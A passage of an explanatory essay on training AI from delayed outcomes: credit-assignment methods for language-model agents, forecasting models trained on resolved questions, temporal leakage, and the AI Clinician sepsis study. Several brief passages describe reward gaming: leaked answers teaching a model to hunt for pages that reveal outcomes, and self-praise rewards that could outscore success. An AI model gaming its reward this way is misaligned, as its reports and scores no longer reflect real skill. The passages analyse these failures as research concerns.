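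The paper's main example is a company that wants to know which of 100 web pages sells the most of a product. Each visitor sees one page at random. Suppose 10,000 people see each page, 2% of them click through to the checkout, and 5% of those buy. Each page then produces about 10 sales. A Monte Carlo estimate uses only those 10 sales, so its typical error is about 32% of the true sales rate.

Temporal-difference learning estimates how often each page's visitors click and multiplies this by the share of people at the checkout who buy. Each page has about 200 clicks, enough for a fairly precise click rate. The purchase rate is estimated from all 20,000 people who reached the checkout, whichever page they came from. The typical error falls to about 8%, and a Monte Carlo learner would need about 17 times as many visitors to match it.

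Cheikhi and Russo prove a general version of this for large samples. They show that the squared error of temporal-difference learning, divided by that of Monte Carlo learning, equals a weighted average over the situations that may follow a given starting point. The quantity averaged is the share of all episodes reaching a situation that came through that starting point. Situations get more weight if they come up often and a lot depends on luck there. The ratio is about 0.06 in the web page example. If episodes from different starting points never reach the same situation before the end, the ratio is 1 and temporal-difference learning has no advantage.

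Temporal-difference learning can have an even larger advantage over Monte Carlo learning when the aim is to compare two options, as it usually is in choosing a policy. Once two paths reach the same situation, temporal-difference learning uses one estimate of what follows for both, so any error in that estimate cancels out in the comparison. In a simulation with 120 steps and five possible situations at each step, temporal-difference learning had about a fifth of the squared error of Monte Carlo learning when estimating the value of one starting point. It did up to 100 times better when estimating the difference between two starting points.

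This depends on the checkout being the same situation for everyone who reaches it. If one page attracts clicks by hiding the delivery charge, its visitors will abandon their purchases more often. The method would still apply the average sales rate to them, crediting the misleading page with sales that never happened. The company could fix this by recording which page each visitor came from as part of the situation. But then no two pages would lead to the same situation at checkout, and temporal-difference learning would give the same answer as Monte Carlo. Cheikhi and Russo leave open how a learner should decide which details of the past to leave out.

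No two shops or careers are exactly alike, so a value function can pool their data only by ignoring some differences. It might treat all florists with 500 customers and $2,000 in the bank as the same, which would greatly reduce the data it needs if the ignored details didn't matter.

### One score for a whole attempt

Many researchers who train language-model agents no longer use value functions. A language model's value function, called a critic, is often another network about as large as the model itself. It takes up a lot of memory and can make training unstable. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular alternative from 2024, replaces the critic with a comparison between attempts.

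The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt receives a reward R at the end. The training program then calculates a score, called the advantage, for attempt i:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes everything in the two successful attempts more likely and everything in the six failures less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing.

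GRPO is a Monte Carlo method that gives good and bad steps in the same attempt the same score. This matters less when a model writes one short solution to an arithmetic problem, but Zhang notes that agents now commonly take 10 to more than 100 turns. His survey includes 56 methods, published between January 2024 and July 2026, that try to assign credit more precisely.

Researchers often test these methods on two sets of tasks. ALFWorld consists of household chores in a text-only world, such as cleaning an object and putting it away. Agents usually get at most 50 steps. In WebShop, an agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description, usually within 15 steps. Most models in these experiments are small, with 1.5 billion or 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

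### Looking back from a success

One way to find the important steps is to look back from a success and consider which actions it makes more likely. Let P(a | s) be the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, and let P(a | s, success) be the same probability among attempts that go on to succeed. By Bayes' rule,

P(a | s, success) / P(a | s) = P(success | s, a) / P(success | s).

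If an agent opens the fridge in half of all its attempts but in 80% of the successful ones, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. Attempts in which it opens the fridge succeed 1.6 times as often as the average attempt, so the action deserves extra credit. An action that makes no difference has a ratio of 1.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use this idea in a method called HCAPO. Language allows too many actions to count how often an agent takes each one, so they add the successful result to the model's prompt and measure the probability the model now assigns to each action it took. They divide this by the average for all the actions in the attempt, limit the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2, and use it to adjust the credit from GRPO. The model doesn't generate any new text, so the extra work takes up only 8.3% of training time.

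With the 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO raised success from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop. The agents also took fewer steps per WebShop task, about 5.8 instead of 7.8. With the smaller model, ALFWorld success rose steadily from 72.8% to 87.0% as the researchers increased the weight on hindsight, which is good evidence that hindsight was responsible for the improvement.

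The shortcut weakens the connection to Bayes' rule. The correct ratio divides by how likely the same action was before anyone knew the result, whereas HCAPO divides by an average over different actions. A routine action that the agent was nearly certain to take anyway can therefore get a high score without having helped. Even when given the result, the model also had some tendency to favour the latest steps. Tan and colleagues found that it readily identified the final "clean object" step as useful but sometimes gave too little credit to finding and opening things beforehand. They compensated by averaging each step's credit with the next step's, which raised ALFWorld success to 96.9%.

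### Mixing coarse and fine credit

Another method, GiGPO, compares steps instead of whole attempts. It groups steps with identical observations, which is the pooling that Cheikhi and Russo describe. If several attempts reach the same closed fridge, the training program can compare what happened after the agent opened it with what happened after the agent walked away. GiGPO assigns credit more finely than GRPO, but each comparison may rest on only a few attempts.

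*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes GACA, which mixes the two kinds of credit in proportions that vary from step to step. It gives more weight to step-level credit when the model had given its response a low probability compared with its other responses in that attempt. The reasoning is that a model tends to be less certain when it has several different actions to choose from, and that choice is more likely to matter.

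GACA reached 98.2% on ALFWorld and 83.6% on WebShop with the 7-billion-parameter model. With the smaller model it reached 96.9% on ALFWorld, where the published GRPO figure is 72.8%. Mixing accounts for less than half of that 24-point gap, because the model still reached 85.9% when the researchers switched off step-level credit in their own set-up, leaving something close to GRPO. The best fixed mixture reached 93.1%, so varying the mixture from step to step added less than four points. Shuffling the weights randomly among the steps of each attempt lowered success to 88.5%, which suggests that surprise helps identify the steps where finer credit is useful.

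### Bringing back the critic

*From Outcomes to Steps* tests whether critics can tell good actions from bad ones. The researchers stopped agents partway through a task, sampled several possible next actions, and ran the task to the end several times from each one to measure how well it did. They then checked whether the critic ranked the actions in the same order. Its rankings were fairly accurate near the end of a task but close to chance far from the end. A critic can predict an attempt's total reward reasonably well and still be of little use for choosing between two actions, because the choice has a small effect on the result compared with everything else that influences it.

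The SCALE method gives the critic a second output, the probability that the agent will eventually complete the task. Much as in RUDDER, an action earns credit when this probability rises, but the credit also includes changes in the probability over the following steps. The training program keeps checking the predictions against actual results and gives them less weight when they are inaccurate. Zhang argues that a critic is only a proxy until someone has checked it in a similar way.

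SCALE beat the best other method in the study by 4.1 points on WebShop with the 7-billion-parameter model, and by smaller margins on ALFWorld and a set of science experiments. It was not best on every measure in two other tests, which involved tool use and gave agents at most 10 steps. In one of these, crediting an action only with the immediate change in probability cut the score from 51.8% to 39.8%. Even in tasks this short, an action's full effect apparently takes a few steps to show up in the critic's predictions.

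The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5 models. PPO is an older training method that uses an ordinary critic.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | ALFWorld, 7 billion | WebShop, 1.5 billion | WebShop, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4% | 80.4% | 51.5% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| HCAPO | 87.0% | 91.4% | 68.5% | 73.8% |
| GACA | 96.9% | 98.2% | 81.0% | 83.6% |
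| SCALE | 93.4% | 97.4% | 78.1% | 83.8% |

These figures don't show which of the new methods is best. HCAPO trained for 150 updates, while GACA's results are the best reached during up to 300. The HCAPO and GACA studies also took their GRPO figures from earlier work, and ALFWorld scores have hardly any room left to improve. Still, all three methods beat GRPO by a wide margin on both sets of tasks, so finer credit seems to help.

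An agent can also judge its own progress. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents write a short assessment before each action. The agent received 0.1 for a positive assessment and lost 0.1 for a negative one, in addition to the usual reward of 1 for finishing the task. For a 4-billion-parameter model, writing the assessments raised the success rate on ALFWorld from 86.7% to 91.4%, and also using them as rewards raised it to 96.9%.

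Unlike RUDDER's rewards, the rewards for self-assessment don't have to add up to the real result. With self-assessments at full weight, an agent that failed but praised itself eleven times would receive 1.1, more than it would for succeeding without praising itself. Wang and colleagues therefore left the self-assessments out of the reward for the first 40 training steps, then phased them in and back out by step 80, so that training ended on the real reward alone. They could do this because real results kept arriving throughout training.

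### Delays of months

A learning round in these experiments is short. One GACA update on ALFWorld used 128 attempts and took about six minutes, so 300 updates took about 31 hours. If the results for each update took 180 days to arrive, 300 updates would take 148 years. Waiting for the end of each game was practical for AlphaGo Zero because it spent about 0.4 seconds on a move, or 80 seconds on a 200-move game.

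GRPO, HCAPO and GACA can assign credit only after an attempt is finished. A company training an AI to run shops could use them to learn more from each result, but it would still complete only about four rounds in two years.

A value function could shorten the wait. Suppose the company spends the first 180 days learning to predict from a shop's figures after 30 days whether it will succeed. It could then score each new policy after 30 days instead of 180, so the remaining 550 days would have room for about 18 rounds instead of three. The company could also start adjusting its estimates for a shop's first week as soon as the second week's figures came in.

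However, this saving starts only after the company has learned how a shop's later figures relate to its final result, which it can't do until some shops have finished. Until then, its estimates could agree perfectly from week to week and still all be wrong, like the row of zeros in the five-step chain. The company could start with a guess based on other businesses, but it would have to wait for final results to check it.

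The value function also depends on the policy and the world that produced its data. When the policy changes, the values change too, because a shop's prospects after 30 days depend on how the AI will run it afterwards. AlphaGo Zero could deal with this by playing thousands of new games under the same rules after each change. The shop company would need another 180 days to collect equivalent data, and in that time a recession might begin or a competitor open.

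Suppose under the old policy, shops with 500 customers after 30 days succeeded 70% of the time. A new policy makes the first order free and reaches 500 customers much more often. The value function scores it highly, so training pushes the policy towards bigger giveaways, whether or not those customers ever pay. The first shops under the new policy won't have final results for 180 days, and by then the company will have made about six rounds of updates based on the same mistake.

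## Forecasting models trained on events that have since happened

A developer can train a model on slow outcomes without waiting for them by using events that have already happened. For example, the developer can give the model news articles from before 1 February 2025, ask for the probability that a central bank will cut interest rates by the end of March, and score the answer against what the bank did. On 1 February the outcome was up to two months away, but the developer can now look it up immediately. The developer can collect thousands of such questions with known answers, and only computing power limits how many rounds of training the model can do.

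Forecasting is the clearest case of language models learning directly from real outcomes. Each forecast is scored against what happened, so nobody has to judge whether it sounds sensible, and a persuasive explanation gets no reward if the probability was badly wrong.

The method works only if the model doesn't already know the answer. A language model's training text ends at its knowledge cutoff date, so developers choose events whose outcomes came later. Many of the questions come from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 60 cents implies a 60% chance, which gives developers a crowd forecast to compare with the model's. Other questions come from Metaculus, a forecasting site that doesn't use real money.

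### Scoring a probability

One event can't show whether a forecast of 60% was right, because an event with a 60% chance fails to happen four times in ten. Developers therefore use scores that favour accurate probabilities on average. Let p be the forecast, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The two usual scores are:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Log score = y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

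A lower Brier score is better, so developers reverse its sign to use it as a reward. Log scores are never above zero, and closer to zero is better.

| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Log score if it happens | Log score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.51 | −0.92 |

The bolder forecast gains a little when the event happens and loses a lot when it doesn't. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on the event's true chance of happening, q. The average Brier score is

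q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is zero only when p equals q, so a model does best by giving the true probability. Scores with this property are called strictly proper, and the log score is another example. If q is 0.6, a forecast of 0.6 scores 0.24 on average and a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.33. The forecast of 0.9 is better than the forecast of 0.6 only if q is above 0.75.

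The second term, q(1 − q), comes from chance that no forecaster can remove. A model that always answers 50% scores exactly 0.25, a useful baseline for the results below.

Researchers also measure calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the events it rates as 70% likely will happen. The calibration error is the average gap between the probabilities a model gives and how often the events occur. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who assigns each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because one of the 100 cardinals is chosen, but they don't help predict which one.

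### Learning from thousands of past questions

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 settled Polymarket questions. For each question, they picked a random date on which betting was open and gave the model headlines from before that date. In a second experiment, they added 100,000 automatically generated questions. They trained on the questions in date order and used each one only once, because the model would have memorized the answers by a second pass.

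The trained model then made seven forecasts for each of 1,265 later questions. The averaged forecasts had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1. The market's prices did better than all three, at 0.151.

A forecaster can be less accurate than the market overall and still have information that market prices don't reflect. In a simulation, the trained model bet on one share in every question and made a profit of $52 on $433 of bets, after allowing one cent a share for fees. The same strategy made $39 with o1's forecasts. Nearly all the trained model's profit came from questions that the market priced between 40 and 60 cents.

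The usual version of GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task, was badly suited to forecasting because it made the model overconfident. 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. This happened because GRPO divides each group's scores by their standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening and the model makes two forecasts, 0.1 and 0. If the event doesn't happen, the forecast of 0 has the better Brier score by 0.01. If it does happen, the forecast of 0.1 is better by 0.19. The forecast of 0.1 scores better on average because its advantage, though rarer, is much larger. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two advantages the same size, so training favours the forecast of 0, which scores better nine times in ten.

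Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme, but the model began to produce gibberish and switch into Chinese mid-sentence, so Turtel and colleagues had to deduct reward for such output separately. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later proved in *AlphaBet* that dividing by the standard deviation can also distort forecasts with more than two possible outcomes, making them overconfident or underconfident depending on the question.

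*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), from a largely overlapping group, went further by generating all its training questions from the news. The model in training was given only articles from before a cutoff date. A second, fixed model used later articles to label whether each event had happened. The training set had 5,120 questions, with outcomes that arrived between a few days and several weeks after the forecast.

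On 293 questions that people wrote for Metaculus, training lowered the Brier score of a 32-billion-parameter model from 0.247 to 0.179 and roughly halved its calibration error, from 0.218 to 0.104. The trained model also beat an untrained model from the same family with seven times as many parameters, which scored 0.211. The median of seven forecasts from the untrained 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.239, so training did more than smooth out random variation.

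The starting score of 0.247 is hardly better than answering 50% every time, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Much of the gain may also have come from better calibration. A calibration error of 0.218 adds at least its square, about 0.047, to a Brier score, so reducing that error could explain half of the improvement or more, even if the model became no better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. A much simpler program that adjusts a model's stated probabilities might achieve some of the same gain. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) recommends comparing training with this kind of adjustment, using the same data and computing power for both.

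The researchers also have a commercial interest in the result, because they work for Lightning Rod Labs, which sells such training data and calls Future-as-Label its "core proprietary methodology". However, they published the trained model and the data, so others can check the scores. The training questions also need to be selected carefully. *Curating the Future* (2026) found that training directly on questions made from daily news lowered performance, and that the questions helped only after selection.

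Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems, obtained a similar result with a larger model. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), published by Thinking Machines Lab, describes how Mantic used the lab's training service to train OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. On a Metaculus test where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Training was steadier with the Brier score than with the log score, perhaps because one terrible forecast can produce an enormous log penalty.

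Mantic had other AI agents research each question beforehand. Training raised the model's score by about 7 points when it had this research and Mantic's forecasting tools, but by only 3 points when it didn't. Without them, the model never reached the score that the model with them had before training.

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, therefore let the model search for its own evidence during training. They used 2,113 Polymarket questions that resolved 7 to 90 days after the forecast. Calibration error fell by 31%, and searches per question fell from 3.8 to 2.25. The model's Brier score of 0.254 was slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, at about 5% of the cost. But answering 50% to every question would have beaten both, with a score of 0.25. The questions were hard, since the researchers had excluded any whose market odds were close to certain, yet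 the market scored 0.189.

### Waiting for tomorrow's news

These projects all used questions whose answers were already available, but *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that waits for events to happen. At 20:00 each day, it collects questions about the following day, and the model searches the web and makes its forecasts. The system stores each attempt in full. At 20:30 the next day, it looks up the answers, calculates the Brier rewards and updates the model.

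Han and colleagues ran this for eight days with three small models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. They saved a copy of each model after every day and tested all the copies on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved from one day's copy to the next. This shows that a developer can store a model's attempts and improve the model by training on them once the outcomes are known, at least when the wait is a day.

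To keep the wait short, the system used only questions it expected to be able to settle the next day. It gathered about 2,000 candidates a day from 72 websites and kept 500. One asked whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April would be between 84 and 85°F. Over five days of observation, an average of 35.65% of the questions still had no answer available at the scheduled time. Some websites were slow to report results, and some events may have been postponed or cancelled. The system discarded those questions, leaving about 320 a day.

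Discarding questions that weren't answered in time may also have skewed what the models learned, since a good forecaster might have predicted that an event would be postponed. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they wasted useful feedback, and leave longer delays for future work. In their separate daily test, they allowed two days for answers instead of one so that more questions would count.

The same eight rounds would last almost four years if each outcome took 180 days. The experiment doesn't show that skill at predicting tomorrow's temperature helps predict whether a start-up will survive for two years, because the test questions also had answers within a day or two.

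Other researchers have responded to the delay by returning to approval-based rewards. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) object that outcomes can take weeks or months and are noisy when they arrive. They had a language model grade each stage of a forecaster's work without knowing the outcome. The grader gave points for behavior such as checking sources and changing a probability only in response to evidence, and a fabricated fact reduced the stage's reward to −1. On 126 Polymarket questions, this training lowered a model's Brier score from 0.162 to 0.147, compared with a human benchmark of 0.134.

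Chai and colleagues argue that outcomes are a poor guide, citing 150 forecasting attempts by leading models that they examined. Attempts with errors in their reasoning picked the right outcome about as often as those without. Luck may have hidden the errors, as the researchers conclude, but the errors may also have done little harm, in which case a marking scheme that penalizes them is measuring the wrong thing. The main results don't include a model trained on outcomes, so they don't show which kind of reward works better. The researchers still needed real outcomes to find out whether their marking scheme had helped.

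### How later knowledge leaks in

A model learning to forecast past events must not see information from after the forecast date, and this is hard to ensure. Many developers have relied on search engines' date filters. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's filter on 393 settled questions. For 71% of them, at least one returned page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41% a page revealed the answer. For a question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the filter correctly returned an article from 2016, but a list of related articles on the page mentioned a launch in December 2023.

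Such leaks make a model look much better than it is. On 93 questions, gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that leaked strongly.

Even a partial leak can remove most of a forecast's measured error. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as something that pulls a forecast part of the way towards the truth. If a forecast made without the leak is 0.4 and the event happens, the Brier score is 0.36. A leak that pulls the forecast halfway to 1 raises it to 0.7 and lowers the score to 0.09. Halving the forecast's distance from the truth removes three quarters of the error because the Brier score squares that distance.

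Leaks during training also lead the model to learn the wrong skill. Attempts in which the model finds the answer will tend to earn the most reward, so training will strengthen the habit of looking for pages that reveal it. That habit is useless for forecasting events that nobody has written about yet.

The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will discover alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be yes, because a no couldn't be confirmed until 2040. Similarly, suppose a developer in 2025 asks a model to forecast, from the standpoint of 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the developer could only know the answer if it was no. At least 10% of the questions in one published set were easy to answer this way. The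 solution is to use only questions that would be settled by now whatever the outcome, as Turtel and colleagues did for their 2025 test.

Training can reveal what happened after the date of a test question. A model that has learned who won an election can easily "predict" who won the primaries. Mantic's training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, but it tested the model on a tournament from the second quarter of 2025. The training questions could therefore have taught the model about events during or after the tournament, which makes the model's 7-point gain less certain. Turtel and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by testing only on forecasts dated after the last training question was settled.

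Checking for leaks afterwards is difficult, and the usual check can raise false alarms. Auditors often compare a model's scores on events before and after its knowledge cutoff, and suspect leakage if it does better on the earlier ones. Zhang and Stadie tried a version of this check on five leading models, using only events after each model's cutoff, which the models couldn't have memorised. Four still failed, because models legitimately know more about events soon after their cutoff than about later ones. With better methods, they found no significant leakage in five models that had looked suspicious on the simple check.

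Betting real money on future events would avoid these problems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) mentions someone who claimed to be using AI to beat the stock market by 25%, and the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. The blog's author believes such claims but admits this one could be luck. A few success stories are weak evidence, since people who lost money are less likely to mention it.

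### Long delays need old models

The knowledge cutoff also limits how long a delay developers can train on. In December 2026, a model whose training text ended that January hasn't read about the last eleven months or so of events. Developers can use those events for questions with outcomes after a week or six months. But to train on two-year outcomes without the model having read about any of the intervening period, they would need a model with a cutoff in 2024 or earlier.

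In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that older models are less capable and don't know about recent trends. They suggest, among other things, using earlier events that current models remember poorly. This would provide more questions, though a model may have learned the consequences of an event even if it can't recall the event itself.

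Going through questions in date order doesn't solve this problem, because by the time the model reaches a question from June, it has already learned from outcomes in May. Paleka and colleagues warn that this only teaches it to forecast over short periods. Developers who want to train on long delays therefore have to use an old model, so using past events no longer avoids the delay.

### Luck and rare events

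On average, a proper score favors forecasts that match the true probabilities, but it can take many events for this to show. Suppose each event has a 60% chance of happening. A model that forecasts 60% has an average Brier score only 0.01 better than a model that forecasts 50%, while luck typically moves the difference on a single event by about 0.1. By the standard used in the comparison of shops, it takes about 750 independent events to tell the two models apart reliably.

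Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much this noise hurts training. He trained a small model in three ways on simple mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. In the first, the model learned from the correct answer. In the second, it learned from a random draw, so if the answer was 60, it was told 100 with 60% probability and 0 otherwise. In the third, it was rewarded only for writing its answer in the right format. After 512 examples, the model got about 75% of answers right with exact feedback, 65% with random feedback and 67.5% with no feedback on the answer, so random feedback was on average no better than feedback on format alone.

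When Levy trained models on the outcomes of real questions, they learned to answer 50% every time. He had more success using market prices as the correct answers, since a price already averages many people's views. His small models then forecast market prices better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. In October 2026 he added that dividing scores by their standard deviation, as is usual, had weakened his results on outcomes. Later projects succeeded with thousands of questions, which suggests that luck in the outcomes slows learning but doesn't prevent it.

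A model that learns to copy market prices can't easily forecast better than the market, and there are no markets for questions like whether a particular accountant will enjoy a new job. Lee and colleagues suggest relying more on market prices for rare kinds of events and more on outcomes for common ones.

The United States elects a president once every four years, so a model has very few comparable cases to learn from. Asking more questions about one election doesn't help much, because the same result determines many of the answers. Paleka and colleagues point out that before an election with even odds, a model could assume that one party will win and base all its other forecasts on that. Half the time, its forecasts would score very well, and the reward would strengthen its overconfidence.

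Ye and colleagues trained models on more forecasts per event by asking for a forecast on several dates before the outcome. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks, and the resulting models made better forecasts than models trained on one date per event. The extra dates teach a model how to respond as evidence accumulates. But they add no new outcomes, so if an election result was a fluke, every forecast about that election is still scored against it.

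### Forecasts and actions

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues describe the outcomes they learn from as "independent of the model". This is what makes old events so useful. The central bank's decision is the same whether the model says 0.9 or 0.6, so one recorded decision can score any forecast that any model makes, even years later. (A widely believed forecast can sometimes help to bring about the event it predicts, as Lee and colleagues note.)

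Actions differ from forecasts because they change the outcome. If an AI charged $20 for its products and the shop failed, the record doesn't show what would have happened at $15.

The career adviser makes some forecasts that the company can score against past outcomes. A start-up's chance of surviving for two years hardly depends on whether one accountant joins it, so the company could train its adviser on what happened to earlier start-ups. But judging whether this user would be better off leaving requires comparing leaving with staying, and at most one of those outcomes will ever be recorded.

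Accurate forecasts can still lead to bad decisions. Suppose half of all shops have good locations, charge $20 and succeed 80% of the time. The rest have poor locations, charge $15 and succeed 40% of the time. A model given each shop's price but not its location would learn to forecast 80% for shops charging $20 and 40% for shops charging $15. Proper scoring would reward these forecasts because they are perfectly calibrated. But an AI that used them to set prices would recommend $20 to every struggling shop, and those in poor locations might lose the few customers they had. Location confounds the comparison, just as savings did for the career adviser, so more records of the same kind wouldn't help.

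## Sepsis treatment learned from hospital records

Developers can also train an AI to choose actions using old cases whose outcomes are already known, and hospitals have many such cases. Their records show what doctors measured, how they treated each patient and who survived, so developers can use 90-day outcomes without waiting for them. But the doctors chose the treatments, often for reasons they didn't write down, and a new policy would often have chosen differently.

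Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to infection. Besides antibiotics, doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow blood vessels to raise blood pressure. The wrong dose of either can cause harm, and doctors vary widely in how they use them. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained a system called the AI Clinician to choose the doses.

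### How the AI Clinician learned

The training data came from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. For each patient, the researchers extracted 48 variables, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, over up to 72 hours, divided into four-hour steps. A clustering program then assigned each patient's condition at each step to one of 750 states, grouping conditions with similar measurements.

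At each step, the AI Clinician could choose one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, including none, which makes 25 possible actions. It received a reward only at the end, +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not.

The researchers built a rough simulator of sepsis from 80% of the records by counting how often each treatment, given in each state, was followed by a move to each other state. They started with a random policy, used the simulator to calculate its value function, changed the policy to pick the highest-value action in each state, and repeated this until the policy stopped changing. They left out transitions that appeared fewer than five times, so that the policy couldn't recommend treatments doctors had hardly ever tried.

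The researchers then tested the policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units in the United States. These records didn't include survival at 90 days, so they used deaths in hospital instead. They estimated the policy's value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. If a proportion m of patients die, the average reward is 100(1 − 2m), ignoring discounting, so these values correspond to death rates of about 8% and 22%. The AI Clinician tended to recommend less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Patients whose doses were close to its recommendations were the least likely to die.

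It would be astonishing if changing the doses of two existing treatments cut deaths by more than half. Komorowski and colleagues noted that all attempts to develop new sepsis treatments over the previous 10 to 15 years had failed. The way they got these numbers therefore deserves a close look.

### Sicker patients get more of the drug

Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 severely ill patients and 1,000 mildly ill ones. A drug lowers the risk of death from 50% to 40% in the severe group and from 10% to 5% in the mild group. Doctors sensibly give it mostly to the severe group.

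| Patients | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 800 | 320 (40%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| Mild | 200 | 10 (5%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 330 (33%) | 1,000 | 180 (18%) |

The drug helps both groups, but 33% of the patients who got it died, compared with 18% of those who didn't. An AI that learned from the bottom row would stop using the drug, and 30% of all patients would die instead of the 22.5% who would die if everyone got it.

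The solution is to compare patients who were equally ill, and the AI Clinician's 750 states are meant to group such patients. This works only if the states capture everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' survival. If a doctor raises the dose because a patient looks grey, and the record doesn't show this, patients in the same state will still differ in how ill they are.

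In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) warn that no statistical test can show that the records include every confounder. Three of the AI Clinician's creators co-wrote this critique, which appeared five months before the AI Clinician paper and used the same Boston database and a very similar method.

The way a program groups patients can also strongly affect which treatments it recommends. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states and trained a policy, then repeated this four times with different random starting points for the clustering. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement with the first policy fell to 14%. The patients were the same each time, so most of the advice depended on arbitrary details of the grouping.

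Researchers also noticed that learned policies tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records had almost no examples of such patients going untreated, so the program estimated that withholding treatment might lead to better outcomes.

### Scoring a policy that nobody followed

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one policy would do, using records that another policy produced. The usual method, importance sampling, gives more weight to records that match the new policy.

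Suppose the new policy is to give everyone the drug in the table. Doctors gave it to 80% of severe patients, so each treated severe patient counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 patients. They gave it to 20% of mild patients, so each treated mild patient counts as 5. Untreated patients count as zero. The weighted number of deaths is 320 × 1.25 + 10 × 5 = 450 out of 2,000, which gives the correct death rate of 22.5%. But each of the ten deaths among treated mild patients counts five times, so a few more or fewer by chance would noticeably change the result.

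With a series of decisions, the weights multiply. Let p be the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action at a given step, and q the probability that doctors would. The weight of a patient's record is

w = (p₁/q₁) × (p₂/q₂) × … up to the last step.

If the new policy always chooses the same action in a given state, p is either 1 or 0. If the doctor chose a different action at any step, the weight becomes zero and the patient drops out of the calculation. The table shows how many records would still have a nonzero weight after 20 steps, assuming that doctors agree with the policy equally often at every step and that each agreement is independent of the others.

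| Agreement at each step | Records that match at all 20 steps | Expected matches among 17,083 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in a million | 0.02 |
| 70% | 0.08% | 14 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 197 |
| 90% | 12% | 2,077 |

If a policy differs from doctors' decisions often enough to be interesting, very little data is left to evaluate it. Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 patients in their test set, but on average only 25 had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. With 25 patients and a death rate of about 21%, chance alone would typically move the estimate by 8 percentage points. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

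The patients who remain also tend to have had short stays, because a short stay offers fewer chances for their treatment to differ from the policy's choices. The 25 matching patients stayed for an average of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. In one of the comparisons, a policy of never giving anyone fluids or vasopressors scored highest. The only patients whose treatment matched it had received neither, and they were mostly less ill to begin with.

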